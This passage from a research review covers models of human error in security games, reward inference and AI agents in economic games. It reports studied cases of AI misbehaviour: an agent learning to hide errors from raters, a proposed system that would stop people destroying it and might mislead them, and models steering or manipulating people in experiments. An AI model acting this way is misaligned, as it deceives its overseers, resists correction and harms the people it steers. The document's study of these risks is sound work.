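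The ordinary logit plans had a similar weakness. In a follow-up with 80 people, more than 10% attacked the least guarded gate under two sets of payoffs that heavily penalized the defender for losing it. Nobody did so when a modified plan guarded it better. People seemed to value a low chance of meeting a guard beyond its effect on the expected payoff.

### Defending without a model

Defenders rarely have much data on attackers, and a wrong β puts the guards in the wrong place. In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that does without a model of human choice. MATCH starts from the attacker's best target, *t\**. For every other target *t*, it limits how much worse an attack there can be for the defender:

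$$U_d(t^*) - U_d(t) \;\le\; k\,\big[U_a(t^*) - U_a(t)\big]$$

*U<sub>d</sub>* and *U<sub>a</sub>* are the defender's and attacker's expected payoffs. When *k* is 1, an attacker's mistake can't reduce the defender's expected payoff by more than it reduces the attacker's. Setting *k* to zero gives the worst-case plan, and a very large *k* gives the plan for a perfect attacker.

In the two-gate example, the condition with *k* at 1 is 10*x* − 2(1 − *x*) ≤ 4 − 6*x*, so the guard can spend at most a third of the time at gate A. The defender's average losses under the four plans are:

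| Plan | Time at gate A | Perfect attacker | Attacker with β = 1 | Attacker with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a perfect attacker | 67% | 0.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| For β = 1 | 30% | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| MATCH, *k* = 1 | 33% | 1.33 | 1.57 | 2.04 |
| Worst case | 17% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

MATCH does almost as well as the plan that is given β. If the attacker is much more careless than expected, the worst-case plan beats both.

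Pita and colleagues had 363 people play 8,823 games against MATCH or a logit plan. In one of the four payoff sets they reused from earlier work, the defender averaged −0.29 points with the logit plan and did significantly better with MATCH. In 100 new payoff sets, MATCH was significantly better in 42 and worse in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52.

The logit plan did poorly largely because its predictions were wrong. A statistical test rejected them in 83 of the 100 sets. Pita and colleagues then re-estimated β separately for 15 sets and got values from 0.01 to 1.39, which fits Zhu and colleagues' later finding that β changes from game to game. Even with these values, the test rejected the predictions in all 15 sets, and MATCH was still significantly better in 8. But Pita and colleagues chose the 15 from sets where MATCH had already won, so this second comparison favoured MATCH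 more than a random selection would have.

### A better model of the attacker

The result raised the question of whether modelling attackers was worth the trouble at all. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the logit rule but replaced the expected payoff with a weighted sum of what players see on the screen. In their model, SUQR (subjective utility quantal response), the probability of an attack on target *t* is

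$$q_t = \frac{e^{\,w_1x_t + w_2R_t + w_3P_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\,w_1x_s + w_2R_s + w_3P_s}}$$

where *x<sub>t</sub>* is the probability of a guard, *R<sub>t</sub>* the attacker's reward and *P<sub>t</sub>* the penalty, a negative number. An expected payoff multiplies the probability by the stakes, so a guard matters more where there is more to win or lose. SUQR only adds them up, as a person might who glances at each number without doing the calculation.

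The choices of 33 people gave weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. Raising the guarding at a gate by 10 percentage points therefore reduces its appeal as much as lowering its reward by 2.7 points. With these weights, SUQR's predictions passed the statistical test for 51 of 100 sets of payoffs, compared with 8 for ordinary logit choice.

Nguyen and colleagues then compared a defence based on SUQR with MATCH. Across all their experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games. Each row below covers 22 sets of payoffs and counts only statistically significant wins:

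| Attackers and conditions | SUQR better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| The same, with MATCH improved | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

(The researchers chose sets in which the plans differed, so the choice of method probably matters less often than these counts suggest.)

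The 27 experts were serving or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They chose somewhat better than the online workers, with an estimated β of 0.91 versus 0.77, but were far from perfect. The SUQR defence did better against them than a plan designed for a perfect attacker in all 22 sets, and the difference was significant in 19.

In the second row, MATCH measured the attacker's losses with SUQR's weighted sum and used SUQR to choose *k*, and most of SUQR's advantage disappeared. So SUQR's gain came mainly from a better account of what people respond to, and a cautious defender can use that account inside a robust method. A defender with only a poor model of the attacker would do better with plain MATCH.

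These experiments leave out much of what makes real attackers difficult. The players were shown exact probabilities, whereas real attackers have to estimate them by watching the guards. The players also competed for small sums and had no reason to mislead the defender. A patient attacker who knows the defender learns from past attacks could carry out a few minor, unusual attacks to draw guards away from the real target.

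### Patrols in the field

The US Coast Guard has used a system called PROTECT to plan patrols in Boston harbour since 2011. Unlike ARMOR, it assumes that attackers choose by the logit rule. Its developers compared its schedules with earlier ones made by people, and had a team of mock attackers assess the patrols. This evidence can show that patrols became harder to predict, but not that the attacker model prevented attacks. There were none to count before or after PROTECT was introduced, and random scheduling with a simpler model might have worked just as well.

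Poaching provides more data for testing such models. In April 2014, rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park tested PAWS, a system that plans patrols by assuming that poachers differ in how rational they are. In later field tests of machine-learned predictions, rangers found more signs of poaching in areas marked high-risk than in areas marked low-risk. This is good evidence that the predictions were informative. It doesn't show that poaching fell, because poachers may move elsewhere and rangers only record what they find on their routes.

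*End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) calls SUQR simple, widely used and effective in practice. It puts SUQR into a neural network and trains it for the defender's payoff instead of for accurate prediction alone. The two aims differ because some errors reduce the defender's payoff more than others. In the two-gate example, underestimating attacks on gate B is much worse than underestimating attacks on gate A. Researchers are still working on what to do when the model is wrong. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) treats deception planned against a logit attacker as insurance against a mistaken model of that attacker.

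### The same method, used on ordinary people

Predicting an attacker's mistakes can help a defender protect something, but the same kind of prediction can also be used to steer people who aren't attacking anyone. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's next choices in a simple task. They trained a second program, by trial and error, to push the network's choices towards a goal. They then let the second program control parts of the task for new people.

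In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. The program had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it still got 157 people to choose its target square 70% of the time. It did this mostly by placing the target's rewards on turns when the person was likely to choose that square, and using up the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose it.

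Success depended on having the right model. A program trained to steer a standard learning algorithm reached only 58% against the network that imitated people, and the program trained on human data reached only 55% against the algorithm.

In another task, people had to press a key at a common signal and hold back at a rare one. They made 11.7 errors on average when the program decided where the rare signals fell in the sequence, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is modest, but the program controlled only the order and had no information about what the person was doing.

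In the last task, which was about trust, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest some of them with the program. The investment tripled, and the program decided how much to pay back. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A second version was trained to make both sides' total earnings equal, and it left a significantly smaller gap than either the first version or the random partner. Dezfouli and colleagues had trained both versions on the same network, so only the difference in goals explains why one exploited people and the other treated them fairly.

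The stakes in these tasks were tiny, and the program completely controlled the rewards or signals. The results show that a learned model can find weaknesses in how people make simple, repeated choices, but not how much a system could influence someone's decision about a mortgage or surgery.

People can also be steered without a learned model. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, wrote a rule by hand for a competition with the same kind of two-option task. The rule gave one option's rewards in an easily spotted pattern, which stopped whenever the person tried the other option. People chose the patterned option 69.8% of the time. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while the rest collected 24.6, so following the pattern left people worse off.

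The competition's organisers drew a different lesson, concluding in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour. Technion UK (2025) names a model called CATIE as the basis of the best schedule, yet Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their handwritten rule beat every other entry. The likely explanation is that the CATIE schedule won among those fixed in advance, while the handwritten rule reacted to each person's choices. Either way, people could still be steered if detailed models of them were forbidden. The ban would mainly make it slower to find a method that works for each new task.

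### Keeping a useful model from becoming a weapon

Critch and Krueger raised the concern in ARCHES (2020) that a detailed model of a person can also be used to deceive that person. An assistant needs to know that its user forgets appointments, skims long documents and gives in after the third reminder, but a salesman could use the same information against the user. As the assistant learns more about its user, the user has to put more trust in whoever set the assistant's goal.

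More capable AI systems make this harder. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, note that an agent who reasons more steps ahead can exploit one who reasons fewer. They told four language models how deeply an opponent reasons, and the models generally found the right reply even at ten steps, far more than people manage. The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 past moves, an ability that a good model of people would supply.

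One response is to limit what the model is used for. A warehouse robot that only has to avoid a worker does not need to store what the worker finds hard to refuse. Laws can also forbid some uses. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A system that costs each of a million people a few cents might not be covered. Limits on use are also hard to check from outside, since the same model can serve different aims, as it did in Dezfouli and colleagues' fair and selfish programs.

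Another reply is to reward the system for leaving the person in control instead of for getting a particular choice. How well this works depends largely on how designers measure control. In the game with two squares, people could choose either square on every turn, so a measure that only counted the available options would have missed the steering.

Developers can also test for steering directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a question of public policy, finance or health, and then either discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, in one case with money. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal.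 In one condition they also told it to use manipulative techniques, and in another not to deceive.

The model could manipulate when told to, and conversations with it changed both beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed. A developer who only counts suspicious phrases in transcripts could therefore approve a model that steers people effectively. Such a check would also miss the programs that Dezfouli and colleagues built, which steered people without using words.

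Comparing the change in people's choices with that of a control group avoids that problem, but it doesn't separate manipulation from honest persuasion, which also changes minds. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure both the techniques and the outcomes. Their results differed by topic and by country, so a model that passes a test on health questions in Britain may still need another on financial questions in India.

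## Can a machine learn what people want if it is wrong about how they err?

A program can steer people if it can predict their next choice, but to help them it must also work out what they want. The same act can point to different wishes. Critch and Krueger give the example of two students who fail the same exam, one of whom was able to pass it and one of whom was not.

A machine learning what people want has to account for their beliefs as well as their ability. Critch and Krueger also describe a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a history of severe reactions to it. An intern who assumes that the doctor's beliefs are correct must conclude that she wants to harm the patient or that the allergy has gone. But if the intern allows for false beliefs, he or she will guess that the doctor doesn't know about the allergy, and will ask her.

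Reward inference means working out what someone wants from what they do or say. Its best-known form, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the reward behind observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. If *B* is the rule that turns a person's wishes *p* into behaviour *b*, the task is to solve *B(p)* = *b* for *p*. The answer depends on *B*, which includes the person's memory, attention, beliefs and slips.

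### One percentage, several explanations

Suppose that *B* is the logit rule and that *g* is how much more a person values option A than option B. The rule then gives

$$\beta g = \log\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)}$$

If the person picks A 73% of the time, the right-hand side is almost exactly 1. The choices therefore fix β times *g*, but neither number separately:

| β | Gap *g* | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
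| 1 | 1 | The person slightly prefers A and chooses with moderate care |
| 0.1 | 10 | The person strongly prefers A but chooses carelessly |
| −1 | −1 | The person prefers B and usually picks the wrong one |

A negative β is possible, since anyone who has two buttons mixed up will behave this way. Watching the person for longer makes the 73% estimate more precise, but all three explanations still fit it.

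The difference between β = 1 and β = 0.1 matters most when a system weighs one person's interests against another's. Suppose Ana and Ben share a delivery robot that can stop at the north or the south end of a hall. A north stop saves Ana one minute of walking, and a south stop saves Ben ten. Both request stops on a touchscreen, but Ben reads the screen's language badly and often presses the wrong button. Each requests the stop they prefer 73% of the time, so Ana's β is 1 per minute and Ben's is 0.1. A robot that assumes a β of 1 for both will estimate that each of them saves one minute, which is a tenth of what Ben would actually save. If a colleague with the same needs and habits joins Ana, the robot will count two minutes saved at the north end against one at the south, and stop at the north end even though a south stop would save Ben ten minutes.

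Such a robot underrates the users who find choosing hardest, including newcomers, tired people and people who struggle with the interface. Rescaling everyone's values to the same range doesn't solve the problem, because it gives each person the same weight regardless of how much they stand to lose.

The robot could estimate Ben's β from a choice whose stakes it already knows. If one stop would mean twenty more minutes of walking than another, a β of 0.1 predicts that he will pick the better stop 88% of the time, while Ana would almost never pick the worse one. But this works only if Ben dislikes walking and is equally careful in both choices. Ben surely dislikes walking, but the robot can't learn that from his button presses. It is doubtful that he is equally careful in both choices, since people's β varies with the difficulty of the choice.

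### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. Even if an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function can be paired with a planner that produces this behaviour. The proof is simple because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

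Scientists who face many explanations for the same data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that this doesn't help. Three explanations of any behaviour are about as short as an explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and would act this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds every time.
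- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and fails every time.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation must contain in some form. A sensible explanation also has an alternative of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite wishes and a planner that always pursues the opposite of those wishes.

An explanation that most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify the strength of each bias. For instance, it has to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an explanation is longer but don't prove it. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but they would first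 need to know which explanation is sensible.

The solution is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which wishes are likely or what counts as a mistake. No amount of observed behaviour can supply them. The intern makes one by assuming that doctors rarely want to poison their patients. Other possible assumptions are that β is positive, or that people who regret a choice as soon as they see the result have made a mistake. People constantly judge one another irrational and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions.

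People don't share all their normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and an experiment in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Designers who build normative assumptions into a system therefore also decide whose judgement it follows.

The theorem applies when any planner is possible. Practical systems always assume something narrower, typically logit choice, so they reach an answer. How good that answer is depends on how much a slightly wrong assumption distorts it.

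### How much harm does a wrong model do?

When a system learns from one person, a wrong value of β may do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the person follows the logit rule, a system with unlimited data that assumes a wrong but positive β will still rank all possible courses of action in the order the person would. If the assumed β is twice the real one, the system infers every gap in value to be half its real size, which leaves the order unchanged.

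By this standard, the logit model tolerates no other error. If the system only has to identify the best action, the model tolerates much more error, because people need only take every action sometimes and the best action most often. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no error by either standard.

The guarantee about β doesn't help Ben, because the robot gets his values and Ana's wrong by different factors. The sum of their values can therefore favor the wrong option even though the robot ranks each person's options correctly. The same error can occur within one person, because the theorem requires a single β for all situations. If somebody chooses lunch with a β of 1 and a pension with a β of 0.1, the robot will treat a 73% preference as equally important in both cases.

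Other errors can make the inferred reward very wrong even when they are small. In 2022 Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount rate (how much less a person values future rewards than immediate ones) would lead to a slightly wrong result. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they prove that this is not guaranteed. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all courses of action the same way, to 1. However small the error in the discount rate, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 from the true one, a distance they consider very large. The same is true of errors about what each action leads to.

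Small errors about discounting can grow with the length of the delay. Suppose a person's valuation of a benefit falls by 1% for each day of delay, but a system assumes 2%. If the system infers the benefit's value from what the person will give up today to get it in 100 days, its estimate will be 2.8 times the real value to them. For a benefit a year away, the estimate will be about 41 times the real value.

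Skalse and Abate also prove that when behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, as it does under the logit rule, a tiny error in the observed behaviour can put the inferred reward almost as far from the truth as possible. This can happen when a person is nearly indifferent between two options. With a β of 1, a person who values A at 0.02 more than B chooses A 50.5% of the time, and one who values it at 0.02 less chooses it 49.5% of the time. An error of one percentage point in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Little is at stake when the values differ by 0.02, but with a β of 0.001 the same percentages would mean a difference of 20.

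### Guarantees and typical cases

These theorems describe what can go wrong, and it may rarely do so. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the system assumes but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. However, this person has to deviate from the model at precisely the actions that the system happens to observe, which is unlikely in practice. Hong and colleagues then prove a more hopeful result:

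$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here θ\* stands for the numbers that describe what the person wants, and θ̃ for the system's estimate of them. *D* is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. As the model improves, *D* shrinks and so does the largest possible average error.

The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity, and *c* measures how strongly it holds. This roughly means that raising the value of an option never makes the person less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails. Even when it holds, the bound can be loose. For a logit choice between two options with a β of 1, 2/*c* is about 19 if the gap in value is at most 2, and about 300 if the gap can be as large as 5.

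They also tested the idea with a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad. They recorded ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The players often crashed before reaching a pad that was off to one side, because they didn't allow properly for gravity. A system then had to infer the pad's location from this behaviour. When it assumed a nearly perfect pilot, its estimates were poor. As the researchers moved the assumed pilot closer to the imitation of real players, the estimates improved, with no sign that a small remaining error in the assumed pilot could ruin them.

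Skalse and Abate object that the condition is hard to interpret and that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They add that Hong and colleagues compare reward functions using the usual distance between two sets of numbers, which can be small even when the two functions rank everything in opposite orders.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they allow for very different numbers of possible goals. In the landing game, the system had to find one number, the pad's position, so a slightly wrong model could shift the estimate only by a limited amount. If a person might want almost anything, some very wrong reward function will fit the behaviour nearly as well as the true one. Designers can make inference more reliable by considering fewer possible goals, but then they have to be sure that the person's real goal is among them.

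### Errors that reveal more than perfect choice

Researchers can't easily check an inference about what a real person wants, because they don't already know the right answer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore used simulated people with goals the researchers had chosen. They gave these simulated people eight kinds of imperfection, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism, and the belief that they could control chance events.

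Systems that treated a systematic bias as noise often did so poorly that they would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep their initial guess about what the person wanted. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A system that assumes the logit rule will conclude that she doesn't value the larger reward much more than the smaller one, and it will become more confident of this if she makes the same choice again.

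An approximately correct model of how people err was often good enough. In many cases, a system that knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one that treated errors as random noise. Even a system that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness did better than the noise model.

Chan and colleagues also found that some imperfect people reveal more about their goals than perfect ones do, provided that the system knows how they err. Someone who always chooses perfectly will take A whether it is better by 1 or by 10. Someone with a known β of 0.1 will take it 52% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, so how often they choose A shows how strongly they prefer it. In 2023, Peter Barnett and colleagues found that when a system can choose which of several people to ask, asking a less rational person is often more informative, if the system knows how rational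 each one is.

Chan and colleagues saw the same effect in a driving simulation, where a system tried to work out which of four possible goals the driver had. Complete certainty about the goal would have scored 1.39 on their scale.

| How far ahead the driver plans, steps | Information gained about the goal |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.004 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the goal, so a system could learn almost nothing about the goal from that manoeuvre. The more short-sighted drivers also merged, unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. A system can therefore learn more from the short-sighted drivers, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a precise model of their error to do so.

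### When people may be teaching

People sometimes act to show what they want. Someone training a robot to stack boxes might exaggerate a movement so that the robot notices it. A system can interpret actions literally, as attempts to reach a goal, or pedagogically, as lessons about the goal. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer when the system might be wrong.

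They prove that it is worse to look for lessons where there are none than to miss lessons that are there. The result follows from how they define the participants. Write *U*(human, robot) for the payoff that the two share. A literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, and a teaching human chooses whatever works best with a literal robot. Therefore

$$U(\text{teaching}, \text{literal}) \;\ge\; U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \;\ge\; U(\text{literal}, \text{expects lessons})$$

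According to Critch and Krueger's summary, the literal robot did better even when people were trying to teach. This is probably because people don't teach the way the model predicts, so a robot that reads meaning into every detail will often misinterpret what they do.

### Learning the errors, or noticing that the model is wrong

Instead of assuming a bias, which can be risky, a system might learn it from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with a neural network that acts as the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. In one version, the network first learned how people plan from tasks where the system already knew what they wanted. In another, it started as a nearly rational planner and then adjusted to fit people's behaviour. Both versions relied on an assumption that behaviour alone could not provide.

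The gains were small. Chan and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues attributed this to the network, which planned less accurately than a conventional algorithm. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team also concluded that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge of them. Both explanations may be correct, in which case a better network would fix only the planning problem.

Jaime Fisac and colleagues took a more modest approach in 2018. Their robot uses the logit rule to predict where a person will walk, but treats β as a measure of how reliable its model is. After each step, it updates the probability of each possible β with Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot initially considers a β of 2 and a β of 0.1 equally likely, and the worker takes a turn that scores two points lower in its model than the alternative. That turn had a probability of 2% under the higher β and 45% under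 the lower one, so the robot now assigns the lower one a probability of 96%. Its estimate of the chance of another such turn rises from 23% to 43%, and it leaves the worker more room.

The robot doesn't need to know why its prediction failed. The worker may be avoiding a spill that the robot can't see, or heading somewhere the designers didn't anticipate. The method therefore suits collision avoidance. It is less useful for helping people, because a low β indicates that the robot has misunderstood the person but not what the person wants. The method also can't detect a wrong explanation that predicts well. If a robot believes that a worker hates the short cut and takes it by mistake every day, its forecasts will be correct and its confidence will remain high.

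### Raters who see only part of what happened

Developers train many language models by asking people which of two responses is better and inferring a reward from their answers. The usual method assumes that raters follow logit choice and can see everything that matters. In 2024, Leon Lang and colleagues examined what happens when raters can't see everything that matters.

Suppose an AI agent installs software and succeeds 80% of the time. A success is worth 10 points and a failure nothing, so the agent's work is worth 8 points on average. The rater sees only a log and assumes that a log without errors means success. If the agent reports errors honestly, the rater also values its work at 8 on average. If it hides them, every log looks clean and the rater values its work at 10. Training on these ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. A perfectly careful rater would make the same mistake,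 so raising β doesn't help.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which an agent wastes effort on making its good work visible. They prove that training on such ratings produces at least one of these problems whenever it fails to produce the best behaviour. A system with a correct model of what raters see and believe can sometimes work out what they want. In other cases, no amount of feedback is enough, because outcomes that raters value differently look the same to them.

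### Assistants that plan with a model of the user

An assistant can also keep learning about the user's goal while it works. Researchers call this an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant share the same reward but only the person knows what it is. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues applied the idea to building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Their program, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the user's actions and the reward, and uses these predictions to plan. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning. In a study with people, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a house.

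The program learned with a simulated user, so its usefulness to people depended on how well that user resembled them. Laidlaw and colleagues built the simulated user by combining imitation of real players with planning, much as piKL does in Diplomacy. The program's success shows that reward inference can work with an enormous number of possible goals if the person's actions reveal them clearly. Building a house is a favourable case, since each block shows part of the plan and people can easily spot a misplaced one. A user who misunderstands a pension scheme will take longer to correct the mistake.

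### Helping without knowing the goal

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose to avoid inferring people's actual goals altogether. Their AI system tries to keep people able to reach a wide range of goals, whichever ones they turn out to have. For each possible goal *g*, let *C<sub>g</sub>* be the probability that the person would reach it if they wanted to, reduced for delay. With the authors' preferred setting, the person's power, measured in bits, is

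$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

Someone who can reliably reach any one of eight goals has 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities means that two certain options count for more than four unreliable ones. To combine several people, the system uses

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where *h* runs over the people and ξ is a positive number. The people with the least power dominate this sum, and a higher ξ protects them more strongly.

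The system needs to predict what people would do for each goal they might have, but it doesn't need to know which goals they actually have. In Heitzig and Potham's example of such a model, a person acts from habit with some probability and otherwise follows the logit rule. Each person has their own β, which may change with the situation.

This model of human limits affects how many options a system should offer. Suppose each option leads to a different goal. More options cover more goals, but they also make it harder for the person to pick the right one. The best number is about *e*<sup>β</sup> − 1, which means 2 options for a person with a β of 1, 6 for a β of 2, and 19 for a β of 3.

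If people sometimes give the wrong order, the system also asks them for confirmation, which it would never do if it were built to assume perfect users. If they err 10% of the time and each request for confirmation reduces the value of the result by 1%, a person who gives an order without confirmation has a *C* of 0.89. Asking once raises *C* to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly.

A wrong β can undo these benefits. If the system estimates a person's β as 3 when it is really 1, it will offer 19 options instead of 2, and the person's chance of picking the right one will fall from 73% to 13%. The system will also overestimate how much power the person has and so help less, which would again put Ben, who struggles with the touchscreen, at a disadvantage.

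Heitzig and Potham list other risks. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if that made their goals easier to reach. It would usually let people pause it, but would probably prevent them from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. They particularly warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour, which would lead the system to "wishful thinking" about how much people can do. So far they have analysed only simple cases on paper, and they call for independent attempts to find flaws.

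## How do AI agents err, and do people and AI agents judge each other correctly?

Heitzig and Potham fear that an AI system may overestimate what people can do, but people can misjudge the system just as badly. To predict how the two will interact, we need to know how AI agents choose and what each side expects of the other.

### Language models in games designed for people

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen studies of language models in games that economists use to study people. Some of the main findings were:

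| Type of game | Models | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | More equal offers |
| Prisoner's dilemma | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 | More cooperation |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Llama 3 | Less cooperation |
| Agreeing on one of two outcomes | GPT-4 and others | Less success |
| Guessing game | GPT-4o and others | Lower guesses |

All the models in the table are now out of date. The review gives comparable numbers for only one difference between models and people. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people cooperated 37% of the time. Two of the fifteen studies had no human players, and many of the others took their human figures from older experiments.

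Teo suggests that a person's choice is the textbook solution plus a correction that comes from limited computing power, and that a language model, having read the textbooks, reproduces the solution to well-known games without the correction. The review's own figure counts against this, because GPT-3.5 cooperated more often than people did in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is never to cooperate. One of the studies gives some support to a weaker version of the idea. It tested the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and neither gets anything if the other refuses, and found that models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution than to what people do.

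Stronger reasoning doesn't necessarily help against people. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, had 20 models play the two-thirds guessing game against recorded human players. They also gave the models questions from an international economics contest:

| Model | Guessing games won | Contest questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 83% |
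| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 96% |

A win rate of 17% is higher than the 10% an average player would have in a group of ten. GPT-4.1 is the oldest of these models and the only OpenAI model in the test without built-in reasoning, yet it won about twice as often as GPT-5.4. Knowing more economics evidently didn't make a model better at guessing what people would do. Newer releases have since replaced all five models.

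The general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues examined most closely also gave less varied answers than people did. Across nine tasks, including games and personality surveys, the standard deviation of the models' answers was 53–70% of that of people's answers. For Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, the figure was 93%. Groups of similar agents can therefore all make the same mistake, as the AI commuters did on the two roads.

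### One level for the whole game

A person who misjudges the other players in the first round of a game can correct that judgment in the second. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether language models do the same. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 per token while the group gains 0.6. A selfish player who reasons well therefore contributes nothing. In the human data, players started by contributing about half their tokens and then gave about 0.91 fewer each round.

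The experiments used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older model family from Alibaba, under 360 combinations of settings. At every size, average contributions rose slightly, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Teo concludes that the models pick a level of reasoning they associate with the type of game and keep it whatever happens.

Steady contributions alone are weak evidence for this. If each agent gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average contribution, a group that starts at 10 will stay at 10, even if every agent tracks the others perfectly. Human groups usually include a few people who give little, which leads the rest to give less, but a group of copies may have no such member to start the decline.

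The last round is a better test, because nobody can reward or punish a player afterwards. When the instructions announced the final round, the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. It did respond to the rules, giving 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. When told the others' average contribution, it also raised its own by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, about as much as people do. But it didn't adjust for the lack of later rewards or punishments in a known last round. This may be a limit of small, old models, because Teo cites a benchmark in which frontier models do stop cooperating in the last round.

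The same model guessed 44.4 in the two-thirds game at every randomness setting. That is the highest guess left after two steps of eliminating unreasonable numbers. More randomness generally spread a model's answers around a single guess, whereas people's guesses cluster at several levels. Combining differently configured models came closer to the human spread. A researcher who wants to simulate a realistic crowd therefore has to vary the agents, not just increase their randomness.

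### Games that reveal the depth of reasoning

In many games, a player's choices don't reveal how deeply the player reasons. Suppose two players each claim a share of ten items and get nothing if their claims total more than ten. If a level-0 player claims seven, a level-1 player does best to claim the other three, and a level-2 player claims seven again. An observer who sees a claim of seven can't tell level 0 from level 2. The famous games may also appear in language models' training data.

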